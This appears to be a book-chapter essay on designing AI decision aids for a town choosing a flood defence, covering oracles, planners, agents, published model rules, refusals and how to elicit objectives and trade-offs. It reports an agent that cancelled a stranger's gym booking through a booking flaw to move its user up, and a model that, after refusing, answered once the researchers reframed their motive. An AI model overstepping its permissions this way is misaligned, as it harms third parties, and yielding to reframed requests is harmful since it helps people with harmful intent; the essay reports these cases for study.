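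With either oracle, the user has to supply a question and a way to score the answer. With the low-bandwidth oracle, someone also has to decide which answers are safe enough to go on the list.

### A planner that returns a list

A planner searches for courses of action and reports those that pass a given test. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an arrangement for supervising agents that could become a planner with only a small change. People define the goals, the limits, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. Planning software proposes actions, and a separate predictor estimates their effects. If the software proposes a security patch, for example, the predictor estimates the chance that it will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another flaw. The arrangement compares these estimates with the thresholds before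 it allows the patch. A planner would stop earlier and show the estimates to a person.

The town has to supply criteria and limits, then rank the layouts the software returns. The designers' values affect the result when the software shortens the list. If a search produces 5,000 layouts and 300 of them are undominated, nobody will read all 300. The software could keep the ten cheapest, which favours low cost, or ten spread evenly across the range of costs, which favours variety but may drop an excellent plan because another has a similar price.

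Safety filters can have the same effect. If the designers discard every plan with more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a death, the town may never learn that it could protect another 200 homes by accepting a chance of 1 in 900. It might well refuse that trade, but the town should decide. A planner can fix much of this with little effort by listing each filter it applied, with the number of plans removed, and letting the user change any of the filters.

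### An agent that asks when unsure

An agent also acts on the user's behalf and makes all the small judgements that come up along the way. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user, now third, immediately asked the agent to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation.

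Telling an agent to ask when unsure would prevent this only if the agent detected that it was unsure. A simple rule is to ask whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm of interrupting the user. If the harm of a mistake is rated at 1,000 and that of an interruption at 2, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. But the harm of cancelling a stranger's booking is a value judgement, and an agent that rated it at 1 would never ask.

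The user of an agent has to say in advance what it may access or change, whose interests it must protect and which steps need approval. The agent uses its training to fill in whatever the user leaves out.

### Rules that developers have published

Some companies publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then the user's. If a construction firm built the town's planning assistant, the firm's instructions would generally take priority over a councillor's.

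OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that apply whatever a user or developer asks. Most of the other rules are defaults, which people can change. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of the social good, OpenAI would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

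This protects a user who has stated an aim more than one who has not. If a councillor asks which plan is best and gives no criteria, the system has to use some default criteria. OpenAI wants ambiguous rules to be interpreted according to its general goals, and in the 2025 text one of those goals includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A town considering an unpopular relocation would have good reason to care about that. OpenAI also commits itself to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and it acknowledges that its models do not yet follow the document fully.

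Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and should guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). The code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). This fits Microsoft AI's goal, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, of building systems for particular problems without high degrees of autonomy.

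A model could obey every order to shut down and still rank the sea wall first because its training biased it towards sea walls.

The same gap appears in proposals to build tools instead of agents. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technology, wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three. A highly intelligent adviser that never acts would meet this standard, even if it told the town which plan to choose.

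Anthropic made a contrasting choice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in the model to giving it strict rules. Anthropic still includes a few absolute prohibitions, gives priority to not undermining human oversight, and asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The argument for giving a model values is that no rulebook can cover every case. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on how well they reason about human values. The drawback for the town is that the model's values can influence its advice, and if the model is popular, the same values would reach thousands of other towns.

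### Refusing a request

All these companies also want their models to refuse some requests, and a refusal is a value judgement made on the user's behalf. Suppose someone asks the town's system where the sea wall is weakest. An engineer could use the answer to repair the wall, and a saboteur could use it to cause a flood. Say that one asker in 10,000 is a saboteur, each answer to an honest asker does 50 units of good, and each answer to a saboteur does 1,000,000 units of harm. Answering everyone then does an average of 100 units of harm and about 50 units of good per request, so refusing is better. If one asker in 50,000 is a saboteur, the average harm falls to 20 units and answering is better.

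Evidence can help estimate the number of saboteurs, but how many delayed repairs are as bad as one flood is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle. When the system refuses to help an engineer, its designers have made that judgement for the engineer.

In OpenAI's examples, its models should refuse to help someone make a bomb but agree to help someone start a tobacco company. Most people would probably accept both, yet tobacco kills far more people than homemade bombs do. The difference must therefore also depend on things other than the number of deaths, such as what the law allows and which risks adults may choose for themselves.

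A system that tries to help only honest users can be deceived about why they are asking. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to look out for, it gave them a list.

They then proved that in some settings no answer can avoid this conflict completely. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power and can see the AI's advice. Knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's best strategy much easier to calculate. If the advice always lets the defender find their best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at calculating can always find their own best strategy too.

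The theorem rules out perfect help for the defender, but partial help can sometimes avoid the conflict. One game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time if the AI advises neither player or fully advises both. If the AI announces the situation only when that helps the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time.

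Silence can also reveal information. In another of their games, an AI reveals when a defender is strong, to deter an attack. The attacker learns to read silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Similarly, a guardrail that answered questions about every part of the sea wall except the north end could reveal that the north end is weak.

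Mattsson and colleagues suggest checking who is asking, as AI companies already do when they limit access to some frontier models to approved organisations. The town could give detailed answers only to engineers with a council login. Someone would then have to judge whom to trust, and a patient attacker could still pose as an honest user.

### Matching the design to the decision

A sea wall costs a great deal and may stand for decades, so the town has good reason to limit the system to forecasts and lists. It can throw out a bad plan much more easily than remove a bad wall. An agent makes more sense for chores that are easy to undo, such as booking a hall for a public meeting. In the gym case, the user lost nothing when the agent cancelled someone else's place, so the test for using an agent has to include effects on other people.

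The choice also depends on the user's expertise. A predictor suits the council's hydrologists, who can design plans and know which questions to ask. A planner is better for councillors who can judge a plan but could not design one. Beginners have the most to gain from a system that decides for them, but they are the least able to notice when it has made a choice they would have rejected. When the stakes are high, they would probably do better to use a planner with an expert's help.

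The counterfactual oracle is useful when people have reason to distrust a very capable system but can soon measure whether its answer was right. They must also be able to go without an answer occasionally, so it is a poor choice for storm warnings. A low-bandwidth oracle suits choosing from a short list that people have written themselves, if they can judge the result afterwards.

Sometimes the system should carry out the act even when the stakes are high. When a storm surge is hours away, waiting for a meeting may be the worst option. The Maeslant Barrier closes automatically at a water level that people chose in advance. The same approach could work elsewhere if one measurable number captures most of what matters and someone can step in when it doesn't.

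The town could use a planner to search for layouts for its four flood plans, and a separate predictor to check the best few. An agent could arrange site visits but have no authority to sign contracts or spend money. Competition may push companies towards selling agents, but the town could still get much the same arrangement by giving an agent no passwords and no budget.

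## Listing what matters before asking the system

A planning system can only compare flood plans on the criteria it receives. A town usually starts with a worry rather than criteria, such as "we can't have another winter like the last one", so it first has to turn that worry into a list of what matters and then write a question based on the list.

People usually look at the options before they think about how to compare them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls this backward, because options matter only as ways of getting what people want. For example, people who draft air pollution standards usually compare them by the parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

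### Keeney's procedure

The person first lists everything they hope for or fear from the decision, in whatever words come to mind. They can usually add a few more items by imagining a wonderful plan and a terrible one and asking what makes them so. They then rewrite each item as a verb and an object, such as "keep the coast road open".

The next step is to separate ends from means by asking why each item matters. Someone may worry about farm runoff because fertiliser gets into the lakes, and may care about the lakes because of drinking water and fish. The questions stop at something the person wants for its own sake, at least in this decision. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* gives the example of a pipeline company that wants fewer accidents. Fewer accidents would save lives, prevent environmental damage and keep the pipeline running, which cuts repair costs and raises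 revenue. If the company scored accidents alongside lives, damage, costs and revenue, it would count the same benefits twice. Means are still useful for thinking up plans.

Each goal then needs a measure. "Protect homes", for example, could be measured by the number of homes that stay dry in a once-in-a-century storm.

Finally, the person checks the list for gaps and double counting. Suppose some councillors want to keep the marsh because it breaks the waves. The forecast of homes protected already includes that benefit, so the wetland column should cover only the other reasons for keeping it, such as its birds. The best way to find gaps is to combine lists from several people.

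When the town goes through its list, someone notices that nobody has asked who would have to move. Restoring the marsh would flood a lane of 35 houses, and relocation would move people out of the homes it is meant to protect.

| Plan | Cost | Homes protected | Wetland lost | Households that must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall | 80m | 900 | 40 ha | 0 |
| B, restored marsh | 50m | 600 | 0 ha | 35 |
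| C, relocation | 120m | 1,000 | 0 ha | 1,000 |
| D, small wall | 60m | 550 | 25 ha | 0 |

The marsh (B) used to beat the small wall (D) on every criterion, so the system could discard D. Now the town has to compare them. Choosing D would cost another 10m, protect 50 fewer homes and destroy 25 hectares of wetland, but 35 households could stay where they are. The town may decide that D isn't worth it, but the system can't make that decision for them. Relocation also looks different, because the same 1,000 homes give it the best score on one criterion and the worst on another.

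The new measure also leaves something out, because it counts households without separating tenants from owners. If most homes on the lane are rented, the owners might receive compensation while the tenants are told to leave. Counting tenants separately would show how many households face that risk.

### How many aims people miss

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can list their aims without help. They asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice the students had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible aims, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average, they had written down only 6.0 of the 13.6 aims they ticked, and 71% had missed at least one of their own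 top five.

Having more time made little difference. In another of their studies, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 aims they later ticked. They rated the missed aims 6.8 for importance on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for the aims they had listed.

People may tick an aim just because it sounds sensible. As a check, Bond and colleagues included a bogus aim, mentoring other employees, when they asked for the ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that the students didn't rate everything highly, but it is weaker evidence about the ticking, because the bogus aim was never on the master list. Over-generous ticking may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Executive MBA students ranked their main aims a week after listing them, when they were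 less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had not listed the aim they ranked first.

Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate, a disc-drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them. Interviews with 12 executives produced 39 distinct aims, but each executive named only 14 on average. They later agreed that the full list described what the company wanted. The researchers didn't test whether people who miss aims make worse decisions.

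In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same three researchers, Bond, Carlson and Keeney, looked for ways to help people list more of their important aims. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 aims for an internship, and each then received one of six prompts. Five of the six included a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their important aims on the first attempt.

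| Prompt | Average number of aims added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.6 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.8 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.1 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.9 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.6 |

The students rated the added aims about as important as their original ones, so the higher targets didn't just produce padding.

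Giving people examples worked badly. In a separate experiment, some students started with four sample aims for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or ranking. These students later ticked an average of 10.8 aims they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The samples may have kept their attention on reputation and ranking. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to make a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at a ready-made one. In a group, everyone should do this before the discussion starts.

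### What a search does with an unlisted aim

Leaving an aim off the list does more damage when the search is thorough. Suppose a gate for the beach path would add 10,000 to the cost of a sea wall, and nobody has listed beach access as an aim. A local engineer who draws three or four layouts would probably include the gate anyway. A program that searches thousands of layouts for the lowest cost will leave it out, because that saves money and doesn't worsen any listed criterion. The same can happen to anything that isn't on the list, if giving it up improves a listed criterion even slightly.

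The councillors can ask what each plan would make worse than doing nothing would, including things they didn't list. But the answer may still leave out the gate, as with Yudkowsky's music collections.

If the system is a language model, it may include the gate without being asked, because its training text describes many people who like beaches. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this kind of guessing with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when developers updated the model. Putting every requirement into a single prompt also hurt performance, because the models had trouble following long instructions. Newer models may cope better, but a town with a long list could still have the system check its plans against a few criteria at a time.

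People leave things out even when they know exactly what they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat and did so only 34% of the time.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how such gaps affect research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and compared the researchers' first questions with their final ones. In 176 cases, the final question contained something new. The first question had lacked scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare, in 33%.

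They then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. When the questions lacked the scope or the technical terms, the reports met significantly fewer of the original needs in most tests. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that detail was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and seldom asked the user.

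Leaving out preferences did less harm, and Wen and colleagues conclude that users should concentrate on scope and terms. That is sensible advice for research questions, but it doesn't apply well to choosing a flood plan. Their test questions were mostly factual and few contained preferences to remove, whereas in a decision, preferences determine which facts are worth collecting.

The town should therefore include both in its question. It could ask for plans that cost under 120m and protect the harbour district against a once-a-century storm until 2070, with forecasts for each criterion on the list. It could also tell the system to ask before filling any gap.

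### Systems that interview the user

A system can also help write the list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each of the 388 participants would answer new cases.

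The interviews often led to better predictions than the other methods. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't anticipated. But participants responded to the new cases after the interview, so a prediction could be accurate even if a question had changed someone's mind. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the interview uncovered an existing view or created a new one.

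The town needs only the list from an interview like this. A model that predicts what councillors would say is unnecessary and could easily start answering for them. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does answer for its users. A user describes their priorities in ordinary language, and a language model chooses one option from a large set, such as 4,938 university exam timetables. A user who asks to avoid back-to-back exams hasn't said how many of them are as bad as two exams at the same time, so the model has to fill that in. One version turns the request into weights and returns them with its choice, so the user can dispute them. The other picks the best option from each of several small batches, then the best of those, and produces no weights for the user to check.

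An AI can also weaken people's attachment to their own aims. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and measurable, but people felt less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others. A town's criteria don't need this kind of personal motivation, because contractors will build the wall either way. But councillors have to defend the criteria when a plan becomes unpopular, and that may be harder if a chatbot wrote them.

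There is weaker evidence that a tool's biases influence its users' aims. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to choose one of ten values and spend 20 minutes designing an AI product around it, with help from AI tools. Most chose efficiency, which the researchers attribute partly to the tools the designers use every day. That is hard to establish without a comparison group, since busy designers might want efficiency anyway.

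During the session, one designer accepted a list of suggestions that seemed to fit the chosen value, and later realised that it had given "a false sense" of having explored the possibilities. Another noticed that ChatGPT's suggestions reinforced familiar designs. Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble turning their value into concrete ideas, but the effort helped some of them. One who had chosen creativity rewrote the prompt several times and found that the real aim was to make unexpected connections between distant concepts. Two others found this work mentally taxing. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion noticed more problems with it.

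Telling users which values a system favours may also make them more careful. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions when they saw the values attributed to it.

### Recognising an aim or accepting someone else's

An aim that someone else suggests can still be a person's own, as long as the person has reasons for it apart from the suggestion. The MBA students recognised many of their own aims on a list that researchers had written.

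Suppose the system asks whether it matters who has to move, and a councillor immediately remembers a street the town cleared years ago and the families who never came back. The councillor can say which plans would repeat that and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it. The system then suggests "strengthening community resilience". The councillor nods but, when asked, has no idea which of the four plans would be worst for resilience. Who has to move belongs on the list, but resilience should stay off until somebody can explain what it means.

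If councillors write their own lists of what matters before opening the chatbot and mark every later addition with its source, they can see how much of the final list came from the system. They can also put the list away for a week and write a new one from memory. People often forget their own aims, so forgetting one doesn't prove it was never theirs, but they should look again at any suggestion that nobody remembers.

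The town clerk could also mix a few bogus aims, like the one in the internship study, into the system's suggestions before showing them to councillors. These would sound reasonable but be things nobody in town has ever asked for. If the councillors tick them as readily as the rest, their ticks are weak evidence of what they want.

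## Stating trade-offs

Once the town has its list, it still has to decide how much of one thing it would give up for another. The sea wall would protect 300 more homes than the marsh, but the council can't learn from a forecast whether that is worth spending another 30m and giving up 40 hectares of wetland.

### From weights to a winner

The additive model is a standard way to write down trade-offs, and it gives each plan a single score. It rescales every criterion so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1, multiplies each result by the criterion's weight, and adds the products. The weights add up to 1. The town's list also includes the households that must move, but three criteria are enough to show the arithmetic.

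Relocation costs the most, at 120m, and the marsh costs the least, at 50m, so the range is 70m. The sea wall costs 80m, 40m less than relocation, so it scores 40/70, or 0.57.

| Plan | Cost | Homes | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0 |
| B, restored marsh | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| C, relocation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, small wall | 0.86 | 0 | 0.38 |

With weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.4 for homes and 0.1 for wetland, the marsh scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, which is higher than the other three plans. Two other sets of weights that also look reasonable give other plans the highest score.

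| Weights (cost / homes / wetland) | A | B | C | D | Winner | Implied value of protecting one home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.47 | B | 124,000 |
| 0.4 / 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.36 | A | 214,000 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.29 | C | 311,000 |

The last column translates the weights into money. In the first row, a weight of 0.5 spread over 70m gives each million 0.0071 points, and a weight of 0.4 spread over 450 homes gives each home 0.00089 points. Protecting one more home therefore counts as much as saving about 124,000. Most councillors could argue about whether to spend 124,000 or 214,000 to keep a house dry, but few have a view on whether homes deserve a weight of 0.4 or 0.55. A system that uses weights should show these figures next to them.

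The town might reject two of the model's assumptions: that going from 550 to 650 homes is worth exactly as much as going from 900 to 1,000, and that the value of a home doesn't depend on how much wetland survives.

It also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose a fifth plan costs 85m, protects 750 homes and destroys no wetland. No other plan beats it on everything. It scores higher than the marsh only if protecting a home is worth more than 233,000, because it costs 35m more and protects 150 more homes. It scores higher than relocation only if protecting a home is worth less than 140,000. No weights meet both conditions, so the fifth plan never wins. Yet a council that can't spend more than 90m, insists on protecting at least 700 homes and refuses to lose any wetland would have to choose it.

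In real problems too, some undominated options can never win a weighted sum. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) looks at 11 ways to run an emergency department, each trading patients' waiting time against the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. All 11 were undominated, but four could not win under any fixed weights, so a user who sees only the winner of a weighted sum will never see those four.

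### Asking about swings

A councillor's answer to "How important is cost?" is hard to use because it isn't tied to a particular amount. Swing weighting is based on definite changes instead. As *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes it, the person imagines every criterion at its worst and picks the one to improve first. That improvement gets 100 points. The person then does the same with the other criteria.

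For the town, the imaginary starting point is a plan that costs 120m, protects 550 homes and destroys 40 hectares of wetland. Suppose a councillor would first raise the number of homes protected from 550 to 1,000, and gives that change 100 points. She thinks cutting the cost from 120m to 50m is four-fifths as valuable, so she gives it 80, and she gives 20 to saving the wetland. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for homes, 0.4 for cost and 0.1 for wetland. The sea wall then scores highest with 0.62, just ahead of relocation with 0.60.

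*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) chose the method mainly because it is easy to explain and needs few questions, and suggests letting people do it with cards on a large sheet of paper. Its drawback is that nobody would propose a plan as bad as the imaginary one. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of an invasive species, raises this problem and uses a more general method. The expert compares descriptions closer to real experience and may answer with a range, which gives a set of acceptable weights instead of a single one.

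In another method, trade-off weighting, the person compares two imaginary plans that differ on two criteria and adjusts one until they seem equally good, without assigning points. A councillor might say that protecting 900 homes for 90m is as good as protecting 600 for 50m, which values each extra home at about 133,000.

Using more than one method is worthwhile because a few points can change which option wins. In the swing example, the sea wall wins when the wetland gets 20 points, but relocation wins if the wetland gets more than about 23. If the wetland gets 30 and the town also counts the households that must move, giving only 10 points to avoiding all 1,000 moves, the sea wall wins again.

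### Why a weight needs a range

A weight has meaning only for the range it covers. Suppose the town settles on weights of 0.42 for cost, 0.53 for homes and 0.05 for wetland. Of the four plans, the sea wall scores highest, at 0.65, and the marsh scores 0.53. The government then rules out relocation. Nobody wanted that plan, so removing it shouldn't matter.

Without relocation, the most expensive plan costs 80m and the most protective one saves 900 homes. If the software resets the scales to the three remaining plans and keeps the weights, the marsh wins by 0.55 to 0.53. The council's priorities are the same, but the new scales have changed what its weights mean. Before, the weights implied a value of 196,000 per protected home. Now the same 0.42 weight on cost covers a range of 30m instead of 70m, so each million counts for more, and the implied value of a home has dropped to 108,000.

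To keep the original trade-offs, the software would have to change the weights to about 0.28, 0.64 and 0.08, which would put the sea wall first again. A simpler fix is to choose scales at the start, such as 0 to 150m for cost, and keep them when plans are added or removed.

People seem to have trouble making this correction themselves. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of a criterion changed. Someone who calls cost "very important" will often say so whether the plans differ by 3m or 70m.

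How the list divides up the criteria also affects the answers. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people gave a criterion more total weight when they saw it split into parts. If the councillor who gave the wetland 20 points saw "birds" and "fish nurseries" as separate items, and gave each 15, the wetland would have 30 points and relocation would win. Whoever drafts the list could therefore influence the outcome without changing any forecast. The town can check for this by asking the councillor to weight the wetland as a whole, then its parts, and to resolve any mismatch.

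### Asking fewer questions

People can compare whole options two at a time instead of setting weights. This is easy for three options, but n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 105 pairs for 15 options and 44,850 for 300. Adaptive questioning reduces the number of comparisons needed by using each answer to choose the next question.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, proposed a method called ALEC. It looks only for the best option and doesn't try to rank the bad ones accurately. It works like this:

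1. The user answers enough comparisons to link all the options, directly or through a chain. Each answer is a ratio, such as "twice as good".
2. The program finds the scores that best fit all the answers so far and ranks the options.
3. It asks the user to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option that the user hasn't yet compared with it. Once the leader has faced every rival, the program moves on to the option in second place.
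4. After each answer, it recalculates the scores and the ranking. The leader may change.
5. It stops when a further question is unlikely to matter, or after 2n extra questions.

Asking for a direct comparison of two options gives more information about the difference between them than any other single question. If the options have been compared only through a third, their estimated difference contains the errors of two answers, so its variance is twice that of one answer's error. Adding a direct comparison cuts the variance to two-thirds of that of one answer's error.

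For the stopping rule, the user chooses a tolerance, such as allowing the chosen option's score to be up to 5% below the best option's. The program estimates the chance that each other option beats the current leading option by more than the tolerance, then adds these chances together. It stops when the sum is 10% or less.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek demonstrate the method on an old set of judgements comparing the consumption of seven drinks in 21 pairs. The program starts with six answers, which put water first. It then selects two more comparisons, water with tea and water with beer. Those answers reduce the estimated chance that water isn't really first from at most 35% to at most 5%, so the program can stop after 8 of the 21 comparisons. This calculation uses the less cautious of two assumptions about how noisy the answers are.

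They also ran thousands of simulations, in which a computer invented the true scores and added random errors to the answers. With 15 options, ALEC used 45 comparisons instead of 105 and lost almost no accuracy:

| Errors in the answers | Best option found with 45 comparisons | With all 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Large | 65.2% | 67.5% |

With the more cautious noise assumption, the stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra questions the program could have asked. When the rule stopped the questioning, the chosen option fell short by more than the 5% tolerance in at most 9.5% of cases, close to the rule's 10% limit. ALEC was clearly more accurate than an older adaptive method in most of the larger problems, but about as accurate as an improved version of that method.

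The method has been tested only on simulated users, who don't get tired and whose errors don't depend on the previous question. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is a test with human users. The method also handles only one criterion at a time, so the town would have to ask which plan is better overall, or run the method separately for each item on the list.

Adaptive questioning bases each question on earlier answers, a weakness that matters particularly for value judgements. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral views changed partway through the questions. When the cases had few features, one adaptive method recovered quickly. When the cases had many features and the change was drastic, both methods tested did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.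 Adaptive questions also lost their advantage when the software's model of how people decide was wrong, for example when it assumed that people weigh the features but the person followed a series of if-then rules.

### Answers that change from day to day

People's answers to moral questions do change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions recurred in a different layout.

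Participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three repeated questions where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the questions. When a window asked them to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The best predictor of switching was how close the decision was. People were more likely to switch when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

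Close calls reveal the most about a user's weights, but the user may not answer them consistently. If a councillor prefers a plan that protects 300 more homes for 1m, the system learns very little about those weights. A choice that the councillor finds almost impossible would show quite precisely how much they value a home, but they may answer it differently another day.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, only slightly more than the 73% or so for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When a computer followed one fixed rule throughout, models fitted to its answers still agreed only 89% of the time. The samples were small, and nobody's own kidney was at stake, so a council with a real decision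 to make might be more consistent.

In their larger follow-up, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Models that predicted people's choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

### Settled values or values formed in the asking

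These results fit two accounts of what happens when someone states a trade-off. In the first, the person already has a settled view and reports it with a small error that varies each time. In the second, the person has no view about marshes and houses at that level of detail until asked, and then forms one from whatever the question brings to mind.

If values are settled, the designer's job is to measure them. The system should repeat the difficult questions on different days and take the most common answer. If a councillor reports the right answer 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be right 94% of the time. More questions and better statistics will keep improving the estimate.

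If people form their values while answering, there is no earlier figure to recover, and a majority vote across the councillor's answers would mix first thoughts with later, perhaps better ones. The designer has much more responsibility, because the order and wording of the questions help to create the answer. The system should ask the same thing in several ways, show what each answer would lead to, and give people time to reconsider. When two answers conflict, it should show both and ask which one the person stands by and why.

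Both accounts are probably true of different people, and even of the same person on different questions. The pattern of changes gives some indication of which applies, since random error should scatter answers around a fixed point, while the answers of someone still forming a view should shift and then settle. Boerstler and colleagues raise another explanation, that some people may be indifferent between two patients with similar claims and pick either. They add that the patients themselves are not indifferent, so a designer shouldn't treat such a choice as unimportant.

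A designer who can't tell which account applies should prefer the second approach for a decision like the town's. Showing a councillor two conflicting answers takes a few minutes and does no harm if one of them was a slip. Averaging them could erase a real change of mind.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no right weights to find, even for a person who knows everything relevant. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) defends this view and applies it to AI.

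Chang gives the example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone, having tried both. Neither tastes better to them. Adding whipped cream would improve the pie, but they still wouldn't find it better than the sorbet. The original two therefore can't be equally good, because then any small improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

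The additive model gives each plan a number, so one plan must score higher than, lower than or the same as another. It can't represent a fourth relation. If the council can't choose between the sea wall and the marsh, and still can't choose when the marsh costs 100,000 less, no weights describe its view correctly.

One objection is that the council doesn't know its own values well enough. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain the dessert case, because people have authority over what tastes good to them. Another objection is that the options can't be compared at all. Chang replies that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if comparison were impossible.

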